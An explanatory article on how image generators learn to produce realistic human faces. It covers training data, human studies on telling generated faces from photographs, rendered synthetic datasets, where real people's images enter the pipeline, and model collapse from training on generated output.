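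Stable Diffusion 2.0 shows what can happen when the training data include too few people. Its developer, Stability AI, used an adult-content filter that also removed many harmless pictures. The company's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) says that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", and that users had to work harder to get good pictures of people, although buildings and landscapes had improved. For version 2.1, the company loosened the filter and trained the model further. It reports better anatomy and hands, though the extra training may explain part of the gain. Microsoft's description of version 2.1 for customers, *stabilityai stable diffusion 2 1*, still warns that faces and people may not come out properly.

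An uncanny face is therefore a sign that the generator has learned something about faces, but either it has learned too little or the photographs it learned from are a poor match for the picture someone wants.

### People in scenes

How well a generated face matches a real one depends on the kind of picture. As Farid points out, StyleGAN faces mostly look straight ahead against a plain background, with the eyes level and always the same distance apart, because the developers aligned their training portraits this way. If the designer of the pharmacy leaflet wants the woman at the counter half turned, reading a label under a strip light, the generator has to produce the outline of her nose from that angle, the shadows from the light, and her fingers closed around a box. It could learn almost nothing about these from passport photographs, even a million of them.

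Text-to-image models therefore train on people in many situations. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes the billions of captioned images collected to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. About 13% show people, in portraits, sports and other activities. Even if the collection held only two billion images, 260 million of them would show people. *FireRed-Image-Edit-1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a collection of more than 100 million samples, half of them for text-to-image training. People make up 19.7% of that half, or roughly ten million pictures.

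The model can combine features it learned from different photographs, such as a pose and a type of lighting, even if no photograph shows them together. GLIDE, a 2021 model, could draw a corgi in a bow tie and a birthday hat, but it couldn't combine everything, and failed to draw a car with triangular wheels.

Captions connect the pictures to words. During training the network receives the caption *c* as an extra input, so ε_θ(xₜ, t) becomes ε_θ(xₜ, t, c), where *xₜ* is the noisy picture. It then learns which faces are likely given the words, as well as which are likely in general. A generator trained on photographs without captions could learn what a face looks like from the side, but not that the words "in profile" describe that view.

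Captions can also make pictures look more real. In the last stage of GLIDE's training, the researchers blanked out a fifth of the captions so the model would learn to predict the noise with or without one. When generating an image, they amplified the difference between the two predictions, which pushes the image harder towards the caption. Human judges found the results more photorealistic and closer to the caption than images made without this step.

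Captions on web images are often short or wrong, but they contain names that a machine-written description would miss. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* describes a mixture of original captions, captions written by another model, and combinations of the two. When the developers found the model weak in some categories, they retrieved more pictures, including photorealistic portraits and celebrity images. The new captions covered facial features, expression, clothing, background, lighting and mood. Some datasets are much more detailed. Descriptions in *PortraitCraft* (2026), a collection of portraits annotated for composition, average more than 2,200 characters.

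### Faces that move

In a film, features also have to vary together over time. Ten seconds at 25 frames a second is 250 pictures, and each could pass as a photograph while the sequence looked wrong because the jaw jumped or an earring slowly changed shape. If the person speaks, the mouth must also match the sound.

Still photographs can't teach a generator how a face moves. Two pictures of a woman, one with a straight face and one smiling, don't show which muscles moved first or how long the change took. 3dMD's *Real-World vs Synthetic 3D Face Data* argues that a model can fill the gap with movement that is smooth but wrong. The company sells camera systems that record faces in 3D at up to 120 frames a second, so it has an interest in its broader claim that such recordings set the limit on realism. Ordinary video also records real movement, though only from one angle, and there is far more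 of it.

Adding people to the training data also improves moving faces, but the gains shrink as more are added. *3DRealHead* (2026) describes a system for generating moving 3D heads, trained on 200 people. When the researchers cut this to 100, 50 and then 10 people, quality fell, but to their surprise even ten gave plausible results. They attribute this mainly to random colour changes during training. A short recording of one person can supply hundreds of frames, so ten people can still provide thousands of images.

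## Do generated faces now pass as real?

To test whether people take generated faces for photographs, which FID can't show, psychologists mix the two and ask people which are which. Someone who guesses gets about half right.

The share of generated faces that people catch can mislead, because unsure viewers tend to answer "real". A viewer who called every picture real would miss every generated face but get every photograph right. Researchers therefore use a measure of how well viewers separate the two kinds:

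d′ = z(R) − z(G)

Here *R* is the share of photographs that viewers call real, and *G* is the share of generated faces they call real. The function *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If d′ is zero, viewers can't tell the two apart. If it is negative, they call generated faces real more often than photographs.

### At chance, and more trusted

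In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, Nightingale and Farid (2022) used 400 faces generated by StyleGAN2 and 400 photographs from its training set, FFHQ. They asked 315 people to judge whether faces were real or generated, showing each person 128 of the 800 pictures, and the answers were right 48.2% of the time. Another 219 people, who first learned which flaws to look for and got feedback on their answers, were right 59% of the time.

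A third group of 223 people rated how trustworthy the faces looked, from 1 to 7. Generated faces were rated 7.7% higher on average, according to Lancaster University's announcement of the study, *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces*. If ratings centred near the middle of the scale, that is about a third of a point. Smiles can't explain the difference, since 65.5% of the real faces were smiling and only 58.8% of the generated ones were. Nightingale and Farid suggest that generated faces look more like the average face, which people tend to trust.

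"AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy" concluded that generators had "passed through the uncanny valley". The study measured whether people could detect generated faces and how much they trusted them, not whether they found them eerie. But people probably wouldn't find faces eerie if they trusted them slightly more than real ones.

### White faces that seemed more real than photographs

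The overall score of 48.2% combined groups of faces with different results. Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the same answers in *AI Hyperrealism*, separating the White faces, a quarter of the set, from the Black, East Asian and South Asian ones. Viewers judged 69.5% of the generated White faces to be human, but only 52.2% of the photographs of real White people. For the other groups, the figures were 50.5% and 51.3%, about what guessing would produce. Miller and colleagues call the result for White faces AI hyperrealism, meaning that people judge generated faces to be human more often than real ones.

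They repeated the test with 124 White Americans, using only the White faces. These viewers judged 65.9% of the generated faces to be human, compared with 51.1% of the photographs, which gives a d′ of −0.49. Those who mistook more generated faces for human tended to be more confident.

A negative d′ means viewers could see some difference but misread it. Miller and colleagues had 610 other people rate the faces on 14 attributes, without mentioning that some were generated. The raters found the generated faces more average, familiar and attractive, and less memorable. Viewers in the earlier test had taken good proportions and familiarity as signs of a real face, but the generated faces were rated higher on both. Those viewers had correctly treated attractiveness as a sign of a generated face, but this didn't offset their mistakes. A program that used the raters' average scores correctly sorted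 188 of the 200 faces as real or generated.

Miller and colleagues trace the difference between groups to the training data. About 69% of the faces in StyleGAN2's training set were White, and generators tend to produce whatever is most common in their data. Generated White faces may therefore be especially typical, and typical faces look real. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. Doing so would require training one generator on equal numbers of faces from each group and comparing the results, which they leave to future work.

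*Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar difference in a later experiment using StyleGAN3, the next version. Viewers were generally better at telling generated faces from real ones when the faces were not White, whatever the viewer's own ethnicity. But StyleGAN3 was trained on the same Flickr portraits, along with some artworks, so the experiment could not show whether the portraits' imbalance or something else unusual about them caused the difference.

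In Nightingale and Farid's test, viewers accepted generated faces from less common groups as real about as often as they accepted photographs. However, the researchers had first removed generated faces with obvious flaws, which would have hidden the problem if StyleGAN2 spoiled more of the faces from some groups. Miller and colleagues also warn that when psychologists use generated faces in experiments about race, some groups may look more human than others for reasons that have nothing to do with the people.

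### Faces made to order

ChatGPT users can describe the picture they want, such as a woman of sixty in front of a grey wall, which StyleGAN users can't simply do. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT to generate a matching picture for each of 96 photographs from Nightingale and Farid's set. They gave each photograph to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and asked for a new, fictional person of the same gender and ethnicity, with similar lighting and background. They then adjusted the colour, brightness, contrast and blur of the generated pictures by hand to match the photographs more closely.

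The 110 viewers were right only 43% of the time. Using a statistical model that allows for differences between viewers and between faces, Kramer and colleagues estimate that a viewer had a 20% chance of spotting a generated face and a 62% chance of recognising a photograph as real. The simple averages imply that viewers caught roughly 28% of the generated faces, still far below chance. The d′ was −0.50, about the same as for Miller and colleagues' White faces, although only a quarter of the faces in Kramer and colleagues' study were White. Hyperrealism may therefore extend to other groups when the generator is different, but the overall figures can't show that.

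The next three experiments used 100 celebrities, mostly Hollywood actors. Kramer and colleagues gave GPT-4o a photograph of each celebrity without naming them, and asked for a new picture of the same person in a different pose. These pictures have to look like photographs and also resemble somebody the viewer knows.

In the first of these experiments, 115 people saw one picture at a time with the celebrity's name. They were right 52% of the time, no better than guessing, and had a 32% chance of spotting a generated picture. Familiarity with the celebrity helped only with real photographs. The chance of recognising a real photograph rose from 59% for the least familiar celebrities to 79% for the most familiar, while the chance of spotting a generated picture fell from 34% to 29%. Diel and Lewis had found that distortions disturb people more in familiar faces, but GPT-4o's pictures, unlike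 those distorted faces, probably stayed within the range of how each celebrity looks from one photograph to the next. If so, knowing the face well gives a viewer more reason to accept the picture.

Another 127 people saw each picture between two labelled photographs of the same celebrity. They spotted generated pictures 56% of the time, more often than people who relied on memory. In the last experiment, 120 people saw three unlabelled pictures and had to say which one was generated, or that none was. When one was generated, they picked it 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

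### Experiments in which viewers did better

Other studies have found that people can often tell generated pictures from photographs. For *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues put 149 photographs and 450 pictures generated by Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion on a public website in 2024. In the main phase, 37,568 visitors correctly identified 76% of the generated pictures and 74% of the photographs, even though Kamali and colleagues had left out the pictures that more than 90% of people got right.

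Generated portraits were the hardest to spot. Visitors identified 72.7% of them, compared with 73.4% of candid groups, 76.2% of posed groups and 77.2% of full-length pictures of one person. The gap between portraits and candid groups is tiny, and most of the Stable Diffusion pictures were portraits, so the generator may explain some of the differences. The contrast is clearer among the most convincing pictures. 16% of the generated portraits were in the hardest tenth of pictures, but only 3% of the posed groups were. A portrait against a blurred background has fewer details that can go wrong.

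In larger scenes, the faults are often outside the face. Kamali and colleagues examined the 218 generated pictures that fooled at least a fifth of visitors. They found that 58.7% contained objects that could not work, such as slack guitar strings or a backpack strap that merged into a jacket, and 51.4% contained faults of anatomy. Yet visitors who explained their answers mentioned anatomy about three times as often as objects.

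In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026) showed 54 people only White faces, in greyscale and cropped to remove the hair. Viewers correctly identified both real and AI-generated faces about 65% of the time, with no hyperrealism. So White faces are not enough on their own to produce hyperrealism.

Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, obtained almost the same score. The team, which included Nightingale, showed 172 people aged 18 to 30 a mix of 20 photographs and 20 faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, for 2.75 seconds each. Viewers were right 65.48% of the time, with a d′ of 0.85. They called about 74% of the real faces and 43% of the generated faces real. These percentages are calculated from the paper's figures of 36.82% and 21.34%,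 which are shares of all trials, half of which showed real faces and half generated ones.

The table compares the main results. Hyperrealism means that the share for generated pictures is higher than the share for photographs.

| Test | Viewers | Generated pictures called real | Photographs called real |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, White faces (Miller and colleagues, reanalysis) | 315 | 69.5% | 52.2% |
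| StyleGAN2, other groups (same reanalysis) | 315 | 50.5% | 51.3% |
| StyleGAN2, White faces (new viewers) | 124 | 65.9% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o, fictional people (Kramer and colleagues, model estimates) | 110 | 80% | 62% |
| GPT-4o, celebrities (model estimates) | 115 | 68% | 70% |
| Three diffusion generators, portraits and scenes (Kamali and colleagues) | 37,568 | 24% | 26% wrong, 74% right |
| Cropped White faces (Sulimani and colleagues) | 54 | 35% | 65% |
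| Adobe Firefly, mixed groups (Ivory and colleagues) | 172 | 43% | 74% |

### Why the results differ

How often people spot generated pictures can depend heavily on which generator the researchers choose. In *What you see is not what you get anymore*, Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025) gave 104 people the same task with pictures from five generators. The viewers identified 63.7% of the generated pictures overall but only 29% of those from one model, FLUX.1-dev. These figures don't carry over to faces, because the pictures showed landscapes, buildings and interiors, with only five from each generator.

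The kind of flaw also varies. In Ivory and colleagues' experiment, people who said they relied on skin smoothness were right more often. Viewers also found the Firefly faces slightly more distinctive than the photographs, whereas the StyleGAN2 faces had seemed more average. This fits Miller and colleagues' explanation of hyperrealism, although Ivory and colleagues cite recent evidence that measured averageness doesn't reliably predict how real a face looks.

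Researchers also choose which outputs to show. Kamali and colleagues picked their 450 pictures from more than 3,000. For 39 of the chosen pictures, they later ran the same prompt at least 11 more times and tested all the results. The chosen pictures were harder to identify as AI-generated than 84% of the unselected ones. The designer of the pharmacy leaflet would also make a dozen portraits of the smiling woman and use the best. A test of selected pictures is therefore a fair guide to what a careful user can achieve, but it overstates how often a generator produces a convincing picture.

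Less selective methods also give mixed results. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) used 320 faces made with older versions of Stable Diffusion from simple prompts such as "photo of a woman". The collection's creator had repaired skewed features. When 169 people rated how likely each face was to be AI-made, only 82 faces reliably looked artificial. This doesn't show that the other 238 passed as real, because people were unsure about many of them and the test had no photographs for comparison.

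Results also depend on how closely the real and generated pictures match. Kramer and colleagues removed differences in colour and sharpness that could have revealed which faces were generated. Sulimani and colleagues matched features such as age and eye colour, but took their photographs from a research database and their generated faces from a commercial website. Viewers may have noticed differences between the two collections that had little to do with whether a face was real.

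Finally, the tasks differ, because Ivory and colleagues showed viewers four labelled examples of each kind and gave them practice with feedback. Gray and colleagues' results suggest that such practice could make a large difference. In their study, about five minutes of practice, with signs to look for such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth, raised the share of StyleGAN3 faces that ordinary viewers caught from 31% to 51%. The practice removed the hyperrealism, but these viewers still did no better than guessing overall. "Super-recognisers", people with exceptional memory for faces, improved from catching 41% to 64%.

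Viewing time probably doesn't explain Ivory and colleagues' higher score, because their viewers had little time to look. On Kamali and colleagues' website, visitors caught 72% of generated pictures after one second and 82% after twenty. Someone glancing at a leaflet looks for perhaps a second and hasn't been warned that the woman pictured may not exist, so they would probably miss more generated faces than people in these experiments did.

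No experiment varied the generator, the selection, the matching and the task together, so nobody can say how much each contributes. None of the experiments tested the image and video generators of late 2026. Newer generators probably fool people more often, so the scores around 65% and 75% may already be out of date. The scores are also weak evidence about moving faces. Kamali and colleagues cite earlier work in which people did much better than chance at spotting deepfake videos.

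### Recognisable is not the same as uncanny

A viewer can recognise a face as generated without finding it unpleasant. In Sulimani and colleagues' study, viewers identified about 65% of the generated faces, but had earlier rated those faces as more attractive than the real ones, at 4.6 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale. Many said they looked for skin that was too smooth. Detection rates therefore don't measure uncanniness, and even the less convincing generators may have escaped the problem Parke had with his talking head.

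These results are good evidence that a generator trained on enough pictures of people can produce still faces that don't look wrong. They don't show that such pictures are necessary, because none of the experiments included faces made without photographs of people. StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 learned from photographs of real people, and the diffusion models and GPT-4o almost certainly did too. Kramer and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a real person's photograph as a reference for every face, including the fictional ones.

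## Can realistic people be made without photographs of real people?

Computer graphics is the most likely source of a realistic face made without photographs of people, because a renderer calculates a picture from shapes, materials and lights and doesn't have to learn from photographs. Several research groups also report that synthetic people can replace real images. Whether these are true exceptions depends on where the shapes, skin and movements came from.

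### Film characters and digital doubles

In 2004, the effects company Sony Pictures Imageworks had two films in cinemas with computer-made people. For one of them, *The Polar Express*, cameras tracked reflective markers on the faces of Tom Hanks and other actors as they performed, and artists built characters that followed the recorded movements. Many critics found the characters creepy, especially their eyes. Markers couldn't be placed on the actors' eyeballs, so animators had to add the gaze by hand.

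The film has become a stock example of the uncanny valley and of what happens when artists build people by hand, although its characters were only partly handmade. Their movements came from real actors, while the artists contributed much more to the look of the skin and eyes.

For *Spider-Man 2*, the company made digital doubles of Tobey Maguire and Alfred Molina using a light stage, a device developed by the graphics researcher Paul Debevec and his colleagues. The actor sits still while lights shine on the face from one direction after another, and cameras photograph the face under each light. Because light adds up, a weighted sum of these photographs shows the face under any other lighting:

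I = w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + wₙIₙ

Here *I₁* to *Iₙ* are the photographs, one for each light, and each weight *w* is the new scene's brightness in that light's direction. For a sunset on the actor's left, the photographs lit from the left get large weights. The photographs already show the effect of light passing through an ear, so nobody has to model it.

*Spider-Man 2* won the Academy Award for visual effects, but its digital doubles mostly appeared in fast action shots, which are easier to make convincing than the talking close-ups in *The Polar Express*. A fairer comparison is Digital Emily, a 2008 project by Debevec's group and the animation company Image Metrics. It used light-stage scans of the actress Emily O'Brien in dozens of expressions to make a talking close-up, and became one of the first digital faces that many viewers accepted as real.

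These doubles are digital replicas, so they can't show whether a realistic face that belongs to nobody needs images of anyone.

### A hundred thousand faces from 511 heads

In *Fake it till you make it*, Wood, Baltrušaitis and colleagues (2021) at Microsoft set out to render thousands of realistic people without depicting any particular individual. They wanted the pictures to train software that analyses faces, for example by finding the corners of the mouth. They report matching the best existing methods on two such tasks "without using a single real image during training".

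Their system calculates the shape of each face with this formula:

face = T + (β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + …) + (ψ₁E₁ + ψ₂E₂ + …)

*T* is the template, an average face with a neutral expression, stored as the positions of 7,667 points. Each *S* is a way people's faces differ, stored as a movement of all the points, and its *β* sets how far they move. Each *E* is a movement of the points that produces an expression, and its *ψ* sets how strong the expression is. Suppose one *S* moves the tip of the nose forward by 2 mm per unit, and the *E* for a smile moves it back by 0.5 mm per unit. If *β* is 1.5 and *ψ* is 0.8, the tip ends up 3 − 0.4 = 2.6 mm in front of the template's. Another function turns the head, neck and eyes.

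Real people enter, or stay out, at different stages:

1. **Head shape.** The team took 3D scans of 511 people with neutral expressions, cleaned off noise and hair by hand, and matched each scan to the template's points. They fitted the *S* movements to these scans, along with a set of β values for each person. They then fitted a bell curve in many dimensions to the β values and drew new ones from it.
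2. **Expression.** An artist made the *E* movements. To find out which combinations people actually use, the team fitted a 3D face to photographs with marked facial landmarks, which gave 27,000 sets of ψ values. Landmarks can't capture everything, such as puffed cheeks, so an animated sequence made by hand filled the gaps.
3. **Skin.** The team took 200 skin textures whole from the scans, each 8,192 pixels square. They tried no statistical blend, because models of that kind struggle with wrinkles and pores.
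4. **Hair.** Artists made 512 hairstyles, 162 sets of eyebrows, 142 beards and 42 sets of eyelashes. A full head of hair has more than 100,000 separate strands.
5. **Clothes and surroundings.** Artists also made 30 outfits, as well as hats, masks and glasses. For light and background, the team used 448 panoramic images of different environments.

A program then picked from each collection at random and rendered 100,000 pictures. This took 48 hours on 150 graphics processors and cost about $7,200 by the team's estimate.

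The new head shapes are mixtures, so each of the 511 scanned people had a small influence on all 100,000 pictures. The average of about 196 pictures per scanned person therefore doesn't mean that 196 pictures show any one of them. Each of the 200 skin textures, however, is one real person's skin and appears in about 500 pictures. If the pharmacist from the leaflet had been one of those 200 people, her pores and wrinkles would be on about 500 heads with other shapes and hair.

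A skin texture is also close to a photograph, because it is a picture of a real person's skin spread out flat. The faces were therefore made without photographs of people only in the sense that the software that produced the finished pictures was not given a snapshot to copy.

### What the software's success proves

Wood and colleagues trained a network on rendered faces to find 68 facial landmarks, then tested it on real photographs. On a set of difficult photographs, its average error was 4.86% of the distance between the outer corners of the eyes, compared with 5.77% for the same method trained on real photographs. In a second task, labeling each pixel as nose, lip, hair and so on, a network trained on rendered faces scored slightly higher than one trained on real photographs on one dataset (92.0 against 91.6) and slightly lower on another (90.1 against 90.9).

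These results depended partly on real photographs. People who label photographs mark the edge of a jaw in a slightly different place from where a 3D model has it, so the team trained a small additional network to convert one convention into the other. This network never received a picture, but it learned from labels that people had made by looking at real faces. Without it, the error on the difficult photographs was 8.43%. The step is fair because some of that error was only disagreement about where landmarks belong.

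More importantly, the test judged the pictures by how well they train software, not by how they look to people. A fault that viewers would find eerie may not affect a network that locates mouth corners. The team didn't ask viewers, but they list several faults that viewers might notice. The skin doesn't wrinkle when the expression changes, and some feminine faces have beards because the program picks each part independently. The team calls such combinations "unusual (but not impossible)", but the generator in the nose and mouth example also went wrong by choosing features independently. The head shapes avoid this problem because the bell curve captures which β values tend to occur together, which was possible only because the team had scanned whole heads.

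The pipeline is still a counterexample to one version of the claim, that realistic faces require tens of thousands of photographs, as StyleGAN used. It reached its level of realism with 511 scans and a lot of artists' work.

### Larger successors

Later projects have used more recordings of real people. *DAViD* (Saleh, Aliakbarian and colleagues, 2025) uses 300,000 pictures of faces and bodies rendered with a later Microsoft pipeline. The pipeline draws on the shapes in its training sources and on a library of 3,572 scans, about seven times as many as in 2021. The skin comes from face scans, now with wrinkles that change with the expression. The poses come partly from a large motion capture collection.

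Software trained on the rendered pictures learned to estimate depth, surface direction and the outline of a person. On depth, the larger version did about as well as Sapiens-2B, a much bigger model first trained on 300 million real images. It was slightly better on one measure of error and slightly worse on another. Rendered people can therefore replace a very large number of photographs when the aim is to analyse people.

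The same paper gives some evidence of what artists add. Saleh and colleagues retrained their depth model on renderings of two collections of scanned, clothed people. Its error on one test set rose from 0.253 to 0.278 with one collection and to 0.495 with the other. Scanners record hair as a lumpy surface, whereas the artists' hair has separate strands, so for hair, at least, an artist's version can be more useful than a direct measurement.

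*DAViD* says that synthetic training data offers "strong guarantees for data provenance, usage rights, and user consent". This is plausible in comparison with large photo collections, because a company can ask each person it scans for consent and record the answer, which nobody could do for 300 million pictures. How strong these guarantees are depends on what the scanned people agreed to.

*BEDLAM2.0* (Tesch, Becherini and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar claim for video. It presents a dataset of more than eight million frames of moving people and contrasts it with real data, "typically scraped from the Internet without consent". The dataset's 1,615 body shapes come from a standard statistical body model, and the team chose them using CAESAR, a survey of the body measurements of American and European civilians. The 4,643 movements come from motion capture of real people doing things like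 yoga and talking with their hands. The company Meshcapade supplied the skin textures, a visual effects studio made 40 hairstyles, and a professional designer made the new clothes.

The gaps in *BEDLAM2.0* show how much it depends on these recordings. All the movements came from healthy people, so nobody in it walks with a cane or a walker. It has no children or amputees, and no facial movement. An animator could in principle invent an elderly man with a walker, but would have to know how such a man moves.

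Scans are not really an alternative to photographs either. 80 Level's *3D Scan Store Creators Present Largest Database of High-Resolution Human Head Scans* describes a collection of 82,390 scans of 7,420 people from the British studio Ten24. The studio made the scans from 5,849,690 photographs, or about 71 per scan and 788 per person.

Ten24 advertises that its parts can make about 178 sextillion "unique, identity-safe synthetic human heads". Only ten slots with 200 options each would give more than 100 sextillion combinations. But the combinations contain no more information about human faces than the parts do, and many could look wrong. Only 501 of the scanned faces have the full set of eyes, teeth and hair.

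### Recognising a face without having seen one

The Microsoft projects trained software to analyse people, which may require much less knowledge of them than generating them does. *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case, a network trained on procedural images, which are abstract patterns of colour and texture drawn by short programs. These images contain no people or objects.

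The researchers trained the network to give similar lists of numbers to a small piece of a picture and to the whole picture. They then gave it a memory, a store of real images and the numbers the network computes for them. To classify a new photograph, the system finds the stored images with the most similar numbers and takes a vote among their labels. The network gets no further training, so anyone who wants their picture out of the system can have it deleted from the memory.

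The network did surprisingly well. When it picked which of two pictures was more like a third, its choice matched people's 82.4% of the time, less than one percentage point behind a network trained on photographs of places. On a test with a thousand kinds of object, it was right 37.9% of the time, compared with 47.3% for the network trained on places. Given a celebrity portrait, it found others with a similar appearance and expression, "despite never training on faces".

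This is good evidence that software can compare faces without having learned from any, but not that it can make one. The network is given both portraits, so it only has to detect that they share a smile or a hair colour. A generator has to produce the smile, the teeth behind it and the creases around the eyes, and the abstract patterns contain none of these.

The network's mistakes support the same conclusion. It treated the hub and spokes of a bicycle wheel as unrelated, while networks trained on photographs grouped them together. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues explain that its training data contained no bicycles, so it couldn't have learned that these different-looking parts belong to one object. Generating a realistic image is mostly a matter of combining parts that belong together.

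One of the older sets of abstract pictures in the comparison came from an untrained StyleGAN, whose design alone was not enough to produce faces.

### Generated faces as source data

Generators can now make convincing faces, and developers already use them instead of photographs for many purposes. Developers of face recognition software need many pictures of each of thousands of people, and they have been criticized for collecting them from the web. *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) reports that recognition software trained on the best recent generated datasets outperforms software trained on CASIA-WebFace, a standard set of 494,000 real photographs.

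Borsukiewicz and colleagues traced nine such datasets back to real material, looking at two places where it can enter. The first is the image generator's training data. The second is the input that specifies which person to draw, so that several pictures show the same invented person. This input is often a face embedding, which is computed by a recogniser that was itself trained on photographs.

| Generated dataset | Images | Real photographs behind the generator | Real material behind the identities |
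|---|---|---|---|
| SynFace | 1 million | 70,000 | The same 70,000 |
| SynMulti-PIE | 149,000 | 70,000 | The same 70,000 |
| IDiff-Face | 503,000 | 70,000 | 5.8 million photographs |
| IDNet | 1.06 million | 494,000 | The same 494,000 |
| SFace2 | 1.05 million | 494,000 | The same 494,000 |
| CemiFace | 550,000 | 494,000 | 4.2 million photographs |
| DCFace | 550,000 | 564,000 | 494,000 or 4.2 million photographs |
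| HyperFace | 640,000 | 4.5 million | 5.8, 17.1 or 42 million photographs |
| Digi2Real | 400,000 | 42.2 million | 511 head scans |

All nine generators learned from real photographs, each from at least 70,000. Counting only the generator's training data can understate how many real photographs a system relies on. IDiff-Face's generator learned from 70,000 portraits, but its recogniser had learned from more than 80 times as many photographs.

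Digi2Real takes its identities from DigiFace-1M, a set of rendered faces. *Synthetic to Authentic* (Rahimi, Razeghi and Marcel, 2024) describes DigiFace-1M as independent of real data, but the provenance table traces it to 511 scanned heads. Recognition software trained on DigiFace-1M does much worse on real photographs than software trained on real ones, possibly because the renderings look too different from photographs.

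Digi2Real dealt with this by adding Arc2Face, a diffusion model that generates a face from an embedding. Arc2Face and the rest of the generating system draw on 42.2 million real photographs, more than 100 for every picture in Digi2Real. Those photographs made the people from the 511 scans look realistic. Fewer photographs may well have been enough, but nobody reports the minimum number needed.

Rahimi and colleagues tried similar repairs with much smaller sets of photographs. In one, they searched for the input that makes a StyleGAN trained on FFHQ produce the closest match to a rendered face, and used that match in place of the rendering. The match looks more like a photograph because it is limited to images the StyleGAN can generate. In another, they added noise to the rendering and used a diffusion model trained on real portraits to remove it. They report that recognition software trained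 on the more realistic pictures did better. So although Wood and colleagues' renderings were good enough for finding landmarks, renderings used to train recognition software still benefited from photographs of real people.

Whole-body pictures follow the same pattern. In *PoseDreamer*, Prospero, Kupyn and colleagues (2026) generated more than 500,000 pictures of people in known poses, and report a 76% improvement in image-quality measures over rendered datasets. They say that the pictures "raise no consent issues" because they don't depict real people, but credit the pictures' realism to generators "trained on internet-scale real images".

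*PoseDreamer* also uses photographs of people at other stages. The team took some of the poses and descriptions from people in LAION, a collection of over five billion images from the web. To teach the generator to follow a pose, they used 130,000 pairs of pictures and 3D bodies, many of them from a set of annotated photographs. Nearly everything about the finished dataset's appearance can therefore come from images of real people, even if none of them is recognisable in it.

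### Training on a model's own faces

A developer could use photographs to train only the first generator, then train each new one on the last one's output, but the faces might become less varied. Suppose a simple generator records only the average and the spread of nose widths in 100 faces. It makes 100 new faces from those two numbers, and the next generator learns from them. By chance, a sample of 100 usually misses the most extreme noses. On average, each round reduces the variance (the square of the standard deviation) by 1%, so after 100 rounds only about 37% is left. The widest and narrowest noses disappear first, and nothing in the process can bring them back.

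With tens of thousands of faces, the loss from chance alone would be tiny. But real generators also make mistakes, and the next generator learns those mistakes as if they were features of people. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023), Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues started with a StyleGAN2 model trained on FFHQ, then trained each later model only on faces generated by the one before. Within a few generations, a faint cross-hatched pattern had spread over the faces.

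The researchers also tried keeping only the best-looking output, as a careful user would. The faces stayed clean but grew more and more alike, which someone looking at a single picture would not have noticed.

Mixing the original photographs back in at every round only delayed the decline, but adding enough new photographs each time stopped it. However, *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models on their own Data* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) proves that reusing the original data can keep repeated training stable if the first generator is good enough and the share of real data is large enough. Its experiments with diffusion models, including some on FFHQ, were consistent with this.

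Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that few developers would throw away their old data. They compared replacing the data at every round with adding to it, so that the real data stay in the mix as a shrinking share. For a simple statistical model that predicts one quantity from others, they could calculate the result. If *c* is the error after the first round, then after *n* rounds:

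- replacing the data gives an error of c × n
- adding to the data gives an error of c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds 1.65c

After ten rounds, the errors are 10c and about 1.55c. The second is smaller because each new batch of generated data is a smaller part of the total, so its mistakes have less effect.

The results for faces were less clear-cut. Gerstgrasser and colleagues used celebrity portraits to train variational autoencoders, an older kind of generator that learns to compress pictures and rebuild them. When they replaced the portraits with generated faces, the output soon became nearly identical. When they kept the portraits and added generated faces, the decline was much slower and the faces still varied in major ways, but details such as glasses and accessories disappeared. Keeping real photographs in the training data therefore prevents the worst of the decline,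 though a particular generator may still lose the rarer features.

People can also help by throwing out bad faces before the next round. That adds information, because a person who rejects a face for its odd teeth is using what they know about real teeth. Such a process might need few new photographs, but it would still depend on real people, through the photographs that trained the first generator and the experience of whoever chooses the faces.

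### Reduced, replaced or moved upstream

Developers can reduce the number of images they use. A scan records the head from every side, so Wood and colleagues needed fewer people but a more detailed record of each.

Other kinds of work can also replace some images. Hair made by artists did better than scanned hair, and an animator filled in expressions that the landmarks on photographs had missed. Fine skin detail and natural body movement were harder to replace, and all these graphics projects took them from recordings of people. These are the things people find hardest to describe, like the upper lip that Parke overlooked.

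Developers of generated datasets have mostly moved the use of real people's photographs to an earlier stage. A company that trains its software on Digi2Real can truthfully say that it used no photographs of real people, although someone else used 42.2 million of them earlier. The people in those photographs may find this no better than direct use. *Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024) calls this problem "consent circumvention".

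None of these projects both avoided images of real people entirely and produced a face that viewers took for a photograph. That doesn't prove it impossible, because their makers weren't trying to do it. They wanted useful data at a reasonable price, and scanning someone is cheaper than painting every pore.

### Whether an artist is an exception

Nothing in the evidence rules out a digital sculptor modeling a head on a computer, painting the skin from memory, and rendering a portrait that people take for a photograph. Artists made convincing portraits for centuries before photography. Holbein, for example, drew his sitters in chalk and painted from the drawings.

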